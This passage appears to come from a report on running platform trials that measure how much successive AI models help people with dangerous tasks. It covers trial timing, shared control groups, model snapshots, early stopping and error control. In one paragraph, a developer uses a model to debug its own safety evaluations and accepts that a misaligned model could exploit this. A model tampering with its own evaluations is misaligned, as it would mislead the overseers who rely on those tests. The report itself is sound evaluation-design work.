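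Even if someone repeated a study, the results would be hard to interpret. Another expert pointed out that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to working with AI. A higher score might come from the newer model or from more practiced users. The original participants would also be poor subjects for a second attempt because they would remember the task.

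A platform still needs new people for every model, but it can have everything else ready for them.

### Where the time goes

Four stages determine how long a trial takes: set-up, recruitment, time on task, and grading and analysis. The table gives illustrative durations for a separate trial of one model and for a new arm on an existing platform. Only the eight weeks on task come from a real study, the laboratory trial.

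| Stage | Separate trial (weeks) | New platform arm (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 12 | 2 |
| Recruitment | 6 | 3 |
| Time on task | 8 | 8 |
| Grading and analysis | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 16 |

A platform shortens set-up the most, because it already has its tasks, scoring guide and ethics approval, and a new arm needs only its own appendix and a working connection to the model. Recruitment is faster if the platform keeps a list of people who have already passed its screening. Experienced graders and an analysis program written in advance save perhaps a week. Participants still need the same amount of time to do the tasks.

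Suppose a developer releases a model every six weeks, and the institute begins work on the day of a release. A separate trial produces a result after 30 weeks, on the day the developer releases its fifth newer model. A platform arm produces one after 16 weeks, when the developer has released two newer models and is two weeks from releasing a third.

The platform cuts the delay before each answer by a little less than half, but it increases the number of models the institute tests fivefold. A team that runs separate trials one after another tests a model every 30 weeks, which is one release in five. On a platform the arms can overlap, so the institute can open one for every release and have two or three in progress at any time.

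Part of that fivefold gain is a matter of money, because five teams working in parallel could also test every release with separate trials, at much greater cost. A platform would also miss releases if its laboratory could hold only one arm at a time. With eight weeks on task and a new release every six weeks, the institute would have to skip about one model in four.

Higher throughput helps keep the evidence current because results arrive more often. The single team's latest result would be for a model 30 to 60 weeks old, with five to nine newer models already released. The platform's latest result would be for a model 16 to 22 weeks old, with two or three newer models released. Even so, the platform would never have a result for the developer's current model.

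The example also favors the platform by assuming that a model can be added in two weeks. The specialists surveyed by Park and colleagues thought that adding a treatment to a medical platform takes about three months. If adding a model took 13 weeks, the arm would need 27 weeks in total, and the platform would lose nearly all of its time advantage. An AI model should be easier to add than a drug, which has to be manufactured and supplied to hospitals, but two weeks is realistic only if the ethics board has already approved the general design and the developer cooperates.

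If the final stage took 26 weeks, as long as the gap between the end of the laboratory trial and its publication, a platform arm would last 39 weeks. Organizers could save more time by speeding up publication than by any improvement in recruitment. Before the arm opens, they could write most of the report and agree with their advisers on what they will publish. Officials and developers, who have to act on the results, can also see them before the public does, so their wait can be shorter.

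### How long a decision can wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing. It would also make leading developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait applies to use inside the company, which may begin well before public release. An uplift trial would have to start and finish within those 60 to 90 days to inform the decision about that use.

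| Illustrative design | Stages (weeks) | Days | Fits in 60 days | Fits in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trial | 12+6+8+4 | 210 | No | No |
| Platform arm | 2+3+8+3 | 112 | No | No |
| Platform arm, with set-up and recruitment already done | 8+3 | 77 | No | Yes |
| Platform arm with a one-week task | 2+3+1+3 | 63 | No | Yes |
| One-week task, with set-up and recruitment already done | 1+3 | 28 | Yes | Yes |

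The ordinary platform arm overruns even the 90-day limit by about three weeks. It would fit if participants were ready on the first day, which requires the developer to announce the model in advance. Testing before release would also give more time. A 60-day limit effectively rules out an eight-week task, because it leaves only four days for everything else.

Developers already test their models in a hurry. Anthropic acknowledged that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyze the results. It accepted that a misaligned model could exploit this, but saw no significant risk in this case. Developers may test less capable models without any human participants. Anthropic assessed Haiku 5.5's biological capabilities with automated tests only, because the model wasn't at the frontier.

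A late result can still be useful, depending on what it shows. If a trial finds that a model gave novices substantial help with a dangerous task, and two newer models have since come out, the finding is still a good reason for caution because the newer models probably help at least as much. That isn't certain, since in Anthropic's own expert trial Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. A finding of no uplift loses its value much faster, because either of the newer models could provide uplift. In general, a platform with a 16-week delay would therefore be better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out in the current model.

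### Shorter tasks

Once a platform exists, the time on task is the longest stage left, and shortening it increases the proportion of time the platform saves. A platform arm takes 53% as long as a separate trial when the task lasts eight weeks, and 39% as long (nine weeks instead of 23) when it lasts one week. Many useful tasks take less than a week. METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 gave each person eight hours, and most of the questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues had a 90-minute limit.

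Paskov and colleagues note that the model is also unlikely to change during a short study, and that tight control makes it easier to keep the control group from using AI. But we may learn little from such a study about long projects, and a person attempting something dangerous would probably need weeks or months.

The two biology studies used some of the same models but had different results. Novices gained a lot on computer tasks lasting hours, but showed no clear gain in completing the core laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Length cannot explain the whole difference, because the participants and the kinds of work also differed. The laboratory result is also imprecise. Still, a government that had seen only the computer-based study would probably have expected a much larger gain in the laboratory.

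A short time limit could also hide uplift. On most tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, the scores of people with AI models kept improving as they worked, while the controls' scores hardly changed, so stopping everyone earlier would have made the models look less useful. Complete beginners may need even longer. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI may gain little from it at first but succeed with the same question after six months of learning.

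Asking participants early in a trial whether AI is helping them is no substitute for waiting for the results, because their opinions can change. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, participants who had AI models came to think the models were helping them less, while the controls became more convinced that AI would have helped.

A platform could instead keep the long task and measure progress along the way. Hong and colleagues broke four of their tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. A platform could report such steps after two or three weeks, much as I-SPY 2 used tumor response instead of waiting for survival. But early steps may mislead, because the AI group's lead on them in the laboratory trial did not become a clear lead in finishing the core sequence. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues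 could not tell whether early progress is a poor predictor of success or the trial was too small.

A platform is better suited than a single trial to testing whether results on a short task predict results on a long one. The organizers could test every new model on a short task, get an answer within weeks, and use the long task only for models that seem to be a real advance, perhaps one every ten weeks. After testing several models on both, they could check whether the ones that helped most on the short task also helped most on the long one. At that pace they would have only about five models to compare after a year, so they would have to treat the short task as a provisional guide for some time.

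## What sharing one control group saves and what it costs

A platform can save participants as well as time. Four separate trials need four control groups, while a platform can compare four models against a single shared control group. The saving depends on how many models the platform is recruiting participants for at once. But any chance error in the shared control group affects every model's result.

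### The arithmetic for four models

Suppose the institute scores each participant's work on a numerical scale. Scores in every arm have the same standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely individuals differ. The institute estimates uplift as the average score with the model minus the average score in the control group. An average of n scores has a variance of σ²/n, and because the two groups contain different people, the variances add. With n people on the model and n₀ controls,

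variance of the uplift estimate = σ² × (1/n + 1/n₀).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. In a two-sided test at the 5% threshold, the institute calls an uplift significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true uplift has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point, or 2.80 in all. To detect an uplift of size δ, the institute therefore needs

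1/n + 1/n₀ = (δ/σ)² / 2.80².

If δ is half a standard deviation, the average person with the model would be ahead of about 69% of controls. The right-hand side is then about 0.032, and two equal groups need 63 people each. One trial therefore needs 126 people, a little more than the median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. Four separate trials need 504. If the four models share a control group of 63, the total falls to 315 and each comparison keeps its 80% power.

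The institute can do slightly better with a larger control group, because an extra control improves all four comparisons, while an extra person on one model improves only one. Suppose there are k models and the institute moves k people from the control group to the models' arms, one to each. The larger arms reduce the variance of each comparison by about σ²/n², and the smaller control group increases it by about kσ²/n₀². In the best design these changes cancel, so n₀ = √k × n. With four models, the control group should be twice the size of each arm. Rounded up, that is 48 people per model and 95 controls.

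| Design | People per model | Controls | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate trials | 63 | 252 | 504 | – |
| Equal shared control | 63 | 63 | 315 | 37.5% |
| Larger shared control | 48 | 95 | 287 | 43% |

### When models arrive one at a time

Developers rarely release four models on the same day. Suppose instead that each arm recruits for eight weeks, a new arm opens every four weeks, and each model is compared only with concurrent controls. Two arms are then open at any time. Every eight weeks the platform recruits 63 controls and 126 people for the models, enough to test two models. Two separate trials would need 252 people instead of these 189, so sharing controls saves 25%, compared with 43% in the best design for four simultaneous models.

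Two models that started on the same day would also need 189 people, so the saving shrinks because fewer arms are open at once. With equal groups and m arms open, the saving is half of (1 − 1/m), so it is always below 50%. Making the control group √2 times as large as each arm would reduce the total for two models only slightly, to 184 people.

The 25% reduction also depends on the platform continuing to run. If it closed after four staggered models, the first and last would each spend four weeks without another model to share controls with. The total would be 410 people, 19% fewer than in separate trials.

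Arms overlap only when they recruit at the same time, regardless of how long participants then spend on the task. In the earlier timetable, a platform arm recruited for three weeks and a new model came out every six, so no two arms would recruit at once and sharing a control group would save no participants. The platform could increase overlap by testing several developers' models. It could also recruit more slowly or hold a model back until another was ready, but both would delay results. A platform built for speed may therefore save few participants.

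Non-concurrent controls might recover some of the saving, but time trends could bias the results. *Causal Survival Analysis in Platform Trials with Non-Concurrent Controls* (2026) advises investigators to calculate sample sizes as if only concurrent controls were available. This is prudent because a platform sized to include the older controls would be too small if they proved unusable.

### Dividing participants when arms partly overlap

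The square-root rule assumes that all arms open and close together. In *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*, Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2024) worked out how to allocate participants when a second arm joins later. They fixed the total number of participants and looked for the split between arms that would make the less precise of the two estimates as precise as possible. This suits a platform with models from competing companies, because neither company gets a weaker test than necessary.

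While only one arm is open, half of new participants should join the control group. While both are open, the best split depends on how much of each arm's recruitment happens outside the overlap. If the amounts are equal, the square-root rule holds, and the control group should get 41% of participants and each arm 29%. If they are unequal, the arm with less recruitment outside the overlap should get more participants during it. If half of all participants have joined before the second arm opens, the best design is two trials in succession.

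Using the square-root rule when one arm starts late can leave that arm with a weak test. In one example, based on a cholesterol trial with 92 patients, the second arm opened after a quarter of the patients had joined, and both arms closed together. The square-root rule gave 85% power for the first treatment and 68% for the second, while the optimal shares gave 77% and 76%. When both arms ran for the whole trial, the square-root rule gave barely more power than equal groups (80.5% against 79.8%). Bofill Roig and colleagues say that finding the optimal shares for more than two arms is still an open problem. They suggest giving all the experimental arms equal shares and adjusting only the control group's.

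Changing the share of participants assigned to each group during a trial can also produce a false result. Suppose a model has no effect, and the success rate in both groups rises from 30% in the first month to 50% in the second. The institute recruits 40 people for the model and 40 controls in the first month, then 20 and 40 in the second. Overall, 37% succeed with the model and 40% without it, so the model appears to do harm. Bofill Roig and colleagues avoid this by comparing people within each period and then combining the results. The statistician Kert Viele notes that only a constant ratio guarantees comparable groups.

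A fixed ratio of controls to participants on each model seems the better default for an uplift platform, because fine-tuning the ratio gains little. The ratio need not be one to one. STAMPEDE, the prostate cancer trial, assigned two patients to its control group for every one in each of its original arms, and used equal numbers for arms it added later. A platform with many open arms might also want a minimum share for its controls, because with nine models open and equal groups, only one participant in ten would be a control. *Design Considerations for a Phase II platform trial in Major Depressive Disorder* (2023) describes such a minimum as reasonable.

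### Correlated errors

If the control group happens to contain unusually able people, its average score will be too high. The uplift of every model compared with that group then comes out too low by the same amount. For two models with n people each and the same n₀ controls, the correlation between the errors in their uplift estimates is

n / (n + n₀).

The correlation between two arms' errors is 0.5 with equal groups and one third when the control group is twice as large. It falls because the average of a larger group tends to be closer to its true value. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2020) shows that when two arms share only some of their controls, the correlation shrinks in proportion. In the staggered example, consecutive models share half their controls, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Models two places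 apart share none, so their errors are independent. Staggering therefore reduces both the saving from sharing controls and the correlation that sharing causes.

With 63 controls, the control average has a standard error of 0.126 standard deviations, and about one time in six it will be too high by at least that much. An error of that size makes a true uplift of half a standard deviation look a quarter smaller. It cuts the chance of detecting each model's uplift from 80% to 58%, and an error twice as large cuts it to 21%.

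Sharing a control group is especially risky when the group is small and successes are rare. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, five controls completed the core tasks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 15%. If that trial had compared four models with the same controls, all four comparisons would have depended on those five successes.

The next table shows how often a trial would miss the uplift from all four models if they enter the trial at the same time and each gives a true uplift of half a standard deviation.

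| Design | Total people | Power for each model | Chance of missing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate trials | 504 | 80% | 0.16% |
| 63 per model, 63 controls | 315 | 80% | 3.3% |
| 48 per model, 95 controls | 287 | 81% | 1.6% |
| 63 per model, 126 controls | 378 | 90% | 0.4% |

Sharing a control group the same size as each model's group makes missing all four models about 20 times as likely as in separate trials. The average number of misses is still 0.8 out of four, but the misses are more likely to occur together. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues find the same pattern with two effective treatments and 90% power for each. The chance of missing both rises from 1.0% in separate trials to 3.2% with a shared control group the same size as each treatment group, or 2.3% if the control group is twice as large.

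Sharing a control group also makes false positives more likely to occur together. Howard, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials with a shared control*, considered two ineffective treatments, each tested at the 5% threshold. Sharing a control group of equal size slightly lowers the chance of at least one false positive, from 9.75% to 9.08%, but raises the chance that both treatments falsely appear beneficial from 0.06% to 0.46%, a 7.7-fold increase.

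### Why joint misses matter for safety

People searching for a good drug can tolerate this fairly well. They need one treatment that works, and another trial will often expose a false positive before many patients receive the drug. Howard and colleagues point out that a shared control can even help when drugs compete, because no drug gains an advantage over the others from an unusually weak control group.

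Safety decisions often depend on negative results. A developer may cite a finding of no uplift as a reason to release a model with fewer safeguards. If a strong shared control group hides the uplift of four dangerous models, their four developers could all be falsely reassured at once.

Officials might also take four negative results as four independent confirmations, although all of them depend on the same controls. If separate trials had tested four similar models and one had missed the uplift, the other three would probably have found it, and the disagreement would have given someone a reason to check. With a shared control group, the same error in the controls can make all four comparisons miss the uplift, leaving no disagreement to prompt a check.

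An unusually weak control group would instead make every model look more dangerous than it is, and developers might then restrict several models unnecessarily. That could be costly, but developers would have a strong incentive to pay for another test. They would lack that incentive if the results had falsely reassured them.

Stricter significance thresholds are a poor way to prevent joint false positives. In an example from Howard and colleagues, two separate trials needed 1,632 patients and a trial with a shared control needed 1,224. To make two joint false positives as rare as in separate trials, they lowered the shared trial's threshold for each treatment from 5% to about 1.2%. Restoring the lost power then raised the shared trial to 1,680 patients, more than the separate trials needed. Without the extra patients, the trial would be more likely to miss real effects. They recommend the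 correction only when both results would support a single claim.

Enlarging the control group works better because it reduces the error itself. *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (Huang and Luedtke, 2022) suggests using a larger control group in drug trials. The FDA's earlier draft guidance gave similar advice, according to JD Supra's *Master(ing) Protocols for Randomized Umbrella and Platform Trials*. In the four-model example, doubling the control group from 63 to 126 people uses a third of the 189 people saved by sharing. The larger group cuts the chance of missing all four models from 3.3% to 0.4%, and the trial is still 25% smaller than four separate ones.

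This seems a good use of the saving for any platform whose results could justify removing safeguards. For the most serious decisions, the institute could also repeat a negative finding with new controls. However, a larger control group protects only against chance. If controls secretly used AI, recruiting more in the same way would not remove the bias.

### Comparing models with each other

The shared error that makes it risky to judge all the models together is harmless when the institute compares one with another. Model A's uplift minus model B's uplift is

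(A − control) − (B − control) = A − B.

When two models share a control group, subtracting one model's estimated effect from the other's cancels the control average, including any chance error in it. With n results per group and variance σ² per result, the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n. In separate trials, each model has its own control group and the two control errors do not cancel, so the variance is 4σ²/n.

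Comparing A's scores in one trial directly with B's in another, without using the controls, could be misleading. Randomization would not have balanced differences between the two trials' participants, who might differ in skill, and the later group might have more experience with AI. Subtracting each trial's own control average removes much of this problem but adds chance error. If A and B are tested in the same trial over exactly the same period, the institute can compare their scores directly, because participants were randomly assigned between the two models.

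Partial overlap falls in between. The figures below are based on 63 people per model, 63 concurrent controls for each model, and an assumed true difference between the models of half a standard deviation.

| How the two arms ran | Controls in common | Standard error of the difference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | All | 0.18σ | 80% |
| Half overlapping | Half | 0.22σ | 63% |
| Separately | None | 0.25σ | 51% |

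Two separate trials would need 504 people to match the precision that a platform achieves with 189.

Huang and Luedtke prove a more general version of this for large trials. If a platform and a set of separate trials draw on the same population and put the same number of people on each treatment, the platform's confidence interval for the difference between two treatments is never wider, and it can be narrower even though the platform has fewer controls. In one calculation, a platform with 5,250 people had 69% power to show that one treatment was not much worse than another, while separate trials with 7,000 people had 50%.

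They also simulated ten vaccines that entered and left a platform at different times, which is closer to how AI models would arrive. The platform enrolled 42% fewer people than separate trials, and its comparisons between vaccines were at least as precise in every setting they tried.

When arms don't fully overlap, these comparisons depend on what Huang and Luedtke call a constancy condition. Each treatment's effect relative to the control must stay the same over time, even if the control group's results change. This is plausible for many vaccines but less certain for AI models, since the same model may help people more once they have learned to use it.

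Enlarging the control group by shrinking the models' arms would make comparisons between models worse. The 287-person design, with 48 people per model, has 69% power to detect a half-standard-deviation difference between two models, compared with 80% in the 315-person design. The 378-person design avoids this because it adds controls without shrinking the arms.

Successive models may also differ much less from each other than from internet search. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation with 80% power would take about 252 people per model, even if both models were tested at the same time. A platform large enough to show that each model helps could therefore be too small to show which one helps more.

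## How a model enters, stays fixed and leaves the trial

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, D, and the institute from the earlier examples is running a platform trial. The institute has to decide whether to add an arm for D, what exactly that arm will test, and when to stop it. Unlike a drug, which stays the same from the first patient to the last, an AI model can change while people are using it, and its developer may have replaced it before the arm closes.

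### Which releases get an arm

Testing every release would use up participants on models that add little. The institute can use benchmarks to choose which models to test, because it can run them as soon as it has a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that estimates models' overall capabilities from their scores on many benchmarks. The institute could open an arm whenever a model's estimate exceeds that of the best model already tested in the trial by a set amount. The comparison should be with that model rather than the previous release, because otherwise a series of small gains would never trigger a trial, however large their total.

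Developers might train their models to do well on the chosen benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by comparing two sets of capability estimates, one from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results and one from other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant difference. But that check concerned developers who wanted high scores. Some developers might prefer a low score if it would exempt their model from a misuse trial, so the institute should run the benchmarks itself.

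A more serious problem is that benchmarks test the model without a person using it. Paskov and colleagues write that benchmarks alone are poor predictors of real-world impact. A new tool or a clearer interface could help users a lot without raising the model's score. The trigger should therefore be used only to decide where to spend money first, and a model that falls below it should be considered untested rather than safe. It would also be sensible to occasionally give a trial arm to a model that missed the threshold, to check whether the trigger works.

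### Access before release

If the institute wants a result before model D's public release, the developer has to give it early access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides such access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

An uplift trial needs little of the first two. Participants only need to type questions and read answers, so the developer can keep the model's weights on its own servers. The institute would need to know the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and which tools the model can use. For a misuse study, it would also want a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. All this falls within the lowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose.

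Time is the main difficulty. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access is at the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. Twenty business days, or four weeks, is just enough for a one-week task and its grading if participants are ready on the first day. With one week of access, participants could finish the task, but the result would come after the release. An eight-week task would be too long for either period.

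Security would be harder than in most evaluations because dozens of novices would be using an unreleased model, possibly without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything users do, and confidentiality agreements. For a dangerous task, the institute should probably also require participants to work on its computers at a supervised site.

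Governments can restrict access too. In September 2026 the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The United States has its own voluntary testing framework, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking capabilities. The White House had not published the framework when CBS News wrote *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The master protocol should therefore not depend on early access, and an arm without it can open on the day of release.

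The version that evaluators receive may also differ from the one the public gets, because developers can change a model considerably in the weeks before release. The institute could rerun its benchmarks on the released version and compare refusals. If the two versions differ much, the result applies only to a model that nobody outside the trial will use.

### What exactly the arm tests

"Model D" is too vague a name for a treatment because the arm tests a specific snapshot of the model. The arm's appendix to the master protocol has to specify every part of that snapshot that could affect what participants achieve.

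| Part | What the appendix records | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version identifier | The developer updates or retires it |
| System prompt | Full text | The developer rewrites it |
| Tools | Search, running code, file access | A tool disappears or improves |
| Safeguards | Which ones are on | The model starts refusing more requests |
| User training | Content and length of the course | Instructors learn better techniques |

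Whether to leave the safeguards on depends on the question. A trial with them on estimates what an ordinary user gains from the public product, while a trial with them off estimates what someone might gain after getting around them. If a trial finds no uplift with safeguards on, that may only mean that the model refused to help, so the result would be misleading evidence about the model's abilities. If the institute can run only one arm for a dangerous task, testing without safeguards is more informative, because the developer can change the safeguards after the trial.

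*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that the two groups' screens should look alike except for the AI, so that the trial doesn't measure the effect of a better workspace along with that of the model. Participants' training can bias comparisons between models in the same way. An improved course for model D would make it look better than model C even if the two were equally useful, so every arm needs the same core course.

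An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described how easily a treatment can change unnoticed. The expert's team was designing a cybersecurity study around public models that could run code and install software. Then what was nominally the same model began refusing much more often, and the team no longer had access to the earlier snapshot.

Suppose 30% of controls succeed at a task throughout the trial. Among participants given Model D, 45% succeed until an update halfway through makes the model refuse more requests, and 35% succeed after that. The arm's overall success rate is 40%, an uplift of 10 points. Randomization still makes the comparison with controls fair, but the 10 points is an average of the original model's 15-point uplift and the updated model's 5-point uplift, and doesn't describe either version. The problem is worse if the developer updates the model for only some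 participants at a time, because people in the same arm are then receiving different treatments.

Paskov and colleagues' experts proposed that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label each version and configuration, and offer snapshots through secure research systems. The guarantee for the platform arm in the earlier timetable would have to cover at least the 11 weeks of recruitment and time on task. A longer guarantee would let other researchers repeat the study. The institute can check the guarantee by sending the model the same questions every day and looking for changes in its answers.

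A guarantee can't cover everything. A model that searches the web will find different pages in June and in August, even if its weights never change. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw may also have good reason to withdraw the snapshot at once. The institute should then close that arm and open a new arm for the repaired version, instead of pooling the two versions' results.

### Looking at the results early

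*A multi-arm multi-stage platform design that allows pre-planned addition of arms* (Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues, 2021) sets an upper and a lower limit for each treatment at every interim analysis. The test statistic, Z, is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If Z is above the upper limit, the investigators conclude that the treatment is better than the control. If Z is below the lower limit, they drop the treatment for futility, meaning that it is unlikely to succeed. If Z is between the limits, they keep testing the treatment.

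In their design, the whole trial stops as soon as one treatment succeeds. An uplift platform should close only the successful model's arm, because finding that model D helps people doesn't show whether model E does.

Upper limits are usually strictest at the start. With two looks, the common O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires Z to exceed about 2.80 halfway through and 1.98 at the end, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

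The earlier design, with 63 people per group and a true uplift of half a standard deviation, can also illustrate the lower limit. Halfway through, each group has about 32 people, the standard error is 0.25 standard deviations, and Z is 2 on average. The next table shows the effect of different lower limits at that point.

| Stop the arm if Z is below | Chance of stopping a model with no uplift | Chance of stopping a model with real uplift |
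|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |

A lower limit of zero seems worth including. In simulations by Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026), in *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, adding that limit to O'Brien–Fleming boundaries greatly reduced the number of participants needed and barely reduced power. A more aggressive set of limits reduced the number of participants further but lowered power by about 5%.

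These savings suit medicine because patients keep their usual treatment when a drug is dropped for futility. If dropping it was a mistake, they miss a benefit. For a dangerous task, the same mistake can falsely reassure a developer that its model adds little. An early conclusion of "no uplift" therefore needs a stricter rule than an early finding of uplift, which is the reverse of the usual practice.

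The institute may close an unpromising arm to conserve participants, but it should then report the result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the model gives no meaningful uplift. To support that stronger conclusion, it should first state the smallest uplift that would matter and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. This is a form of equivalence testing, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering when researchers expect little or no effect.

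Small arms can rarely pass this test. With 32 people per group and an estimate of zero, the 95% confidence interval extends to an uplift of 0.49 standard deviations. With all 63 people per group, it extends to 0.35. If the smallest uplift that matters is 0.25 standard deviations, the institute would need about 252 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling it out for a model that gives no uplift. An arm of the usual size should therefore never close early with a verdict of "no uplift".

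Early evidence of danger needs a faster response. An independent committee could privately warn the developer and the government as soon as Z crosses the upper limit, while the arm continues in order to measure the uplift more precisely. If the warning turns out to be false, the developer loses some weeks.

### Randomization that follows the results

Interim results can also change the odds of assigning the next participants to each arm, as in I-SPY 2. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* reports that trials using this method needed 22% fewer people on average than planned. The method may not account for the whole reduction, because 85% of the trials in the review also planned other adaptations, which may have included early stopping.

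Adjusting each group's share of participants as results come in is risky when outcomes change over time. If a useless model's first users happen to do well, the computer assigns a larger share of later participants to it, and any general improvement over time then makes the model look helpful.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response adaptive designs for binary responses*, simulated this in trials of 100 people with success rates that started at 30%. When all arms had the same true success rate and it rose by 8 points or more during the trial, the methods that most strongly favored the leading arm produced substantially more false alarms. Fixed odds were unaffected. In trials with several treatments, a method that never let the control group get less than an equal share of participants was also unaffected. An institute that insists on adaptive randomization should at least protect its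 control group this way.

Besides time trends, adaptive randomization has another problem in misuse studies. It assigns more participants to the models that seem to help most and fewer to those that seem harmless. But showing that a model is harmless takes the most participants, so the method would weaken the evidence where it most needs to be strong.

### How an arm closes

An arm is completed when it reaches its planned size. It is superseded when the institute closes it because a newer model has replaced it, and withdrawn when the developer ends its participation. An arm can also close because of an interim result. The conclusions an arm supports depend on how it ended.

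| Why the arm closed | What readers may conclude |
|---|---|
| Completed | An estimate of the planned precision, for that snapshot |
| Crossed the upper limit | Uplift is likely, but the estimate is probably too high |
| Crossed the lower limit | The arm was unpromising, but uplift remains possible |
| Superseded | A fair estimate with a wider confidence interval |
| Withdrawn | Little, if the developer could have guessed the results |

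Stopping at the upper limit exaggerates the estimated uplift, just as I-SPY 2's graduation rule favored drugs with lucky early results. In the example, where the true uplift is 0.5 standard deviations, the estimate has to reach 0.70 to cross the O'Brien–Fleming limit halfway through. About one arm in five would cross it then, and all of their estimates would be at least 40% too high.

Closing a superseded arm doesn't cause this bias if the institute closes it without regard to its results, but it does reduce statistical power. If model D's arm closes halfway because model E has come out, the chance of detecting the half-standard-deviation uplift falls from 80% to about 52%. Since people may go on using the old model, it is usually better to complete its arm unless the new arm needs the places.

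The institute might instead test later models against a successful one, making it the new control. Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues (2023) studied whether to keep the data collected before such a change in *Design of platform trials with a change in the control treatment arm*. They prove that when all treatments start together, only one analysis remains and the upper limit is positive, as it usually is, keeping the old data can never improve a remaining treatment's chance of beating the new control. A treatment that becomes the control has often had some early luck, and the old data preserve that advantage. The proof doesn't cover treatments that join later, but in their example keeping the old data could reduce power for those treatments too.

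A developer's withdrawal is the most suspicious way for an arm to end, because the developer can often guess how its model is doing, for example by reading participants' conversations on its own servers. The contract should allow the institute to publish whatever it has collected, no matter who ends the arm. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can secure publishing rights, but whether researchers can get them depends partly on how much they rely on the developer.

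### Errors over an unending series

Even if the institute runs every arm well, mistakes accumulate. Suppose it tests ten useless models, each at the 5% threshold, in independent trials. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If all ten models instead give real uplift and each test has 80% power, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Family-wise control limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole series. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so ten models would each be tested at 0.5%. Family-wise control makes sense when a single false alarm would have serious consequences, or when a developer could test ten products and advertise the best result.

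The correction also makes the institute more likely to miss real effects. With 63 people per group, power falls from 80% to 50%, so the institute would miss five of ten helpful models on average instead of two. Restoring power to 80% would take about 107 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the same 0.5% threshold for new claims about AI's effects, even from a single test. That threshold is reasonable protection against hype, but it is a poor rule for a study meant to detect danger because it makes real harms easier to miss.

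A platform with no planned end can't divide the 5% equally among its tests, because nobody knows how many there will be. It can instead give each new test a smaller share, with the shares shrinking fast enough that their total never exceeds 5%. Under one such sequence, which Yao and colleagues use as a starting point, the first model would face a threshold of about 2.2% and the tenth about 0.05%. Power for the tenth model would be only about 26%. This is a poor fit for AI, because the later models, which face the strictest thresholds, are likely to be the more capable ones.

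"Online" error control is meant to reduce this penalty by setting each threshold according to the results so far. *Online error control for platform trials* (Robertson, Wason and colleagues, 2022) compared several versions. One of them, LOND, loosens the threshold as positive findings accumulate. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive findings that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. In simulations of 20 ineffective treatments, testing each at an uncorrected one-sided 2.5% threshold gave at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% of the time under LOND. Across the paper's simulations, LOND often found more of the effective treatments than Bonferroni did.

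When Robertson and colleagues applied these methods to seven results from STAMPEDE, the prostate cancer trial, correcting for multiple tests reduced the number of treatments identified as effective. Uncorrected testing at the 2.5% level identified three. A Bonferroni correction allowing for up to 20 treatments identified one, as did LOND, and two other online methods identified none.

Yao and colleagues extended online control to trials with interim analyses, where new arms can join without advance planning. In their method, a middling or unfinished result tightens the thresholds for later arms, but a clearly promising or clearly unpromising one doesn't. The guarantee on false alarms assumes independent results, and results that share a control group aren't independent. The false-alarm rate still stayed below 5% in their main simulations of 20 arms, but it went above that under some other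 settings. The method had more power than a Bonferroni correction adapted for interim analyses only when the trial had to allow for more than about 20 arms.

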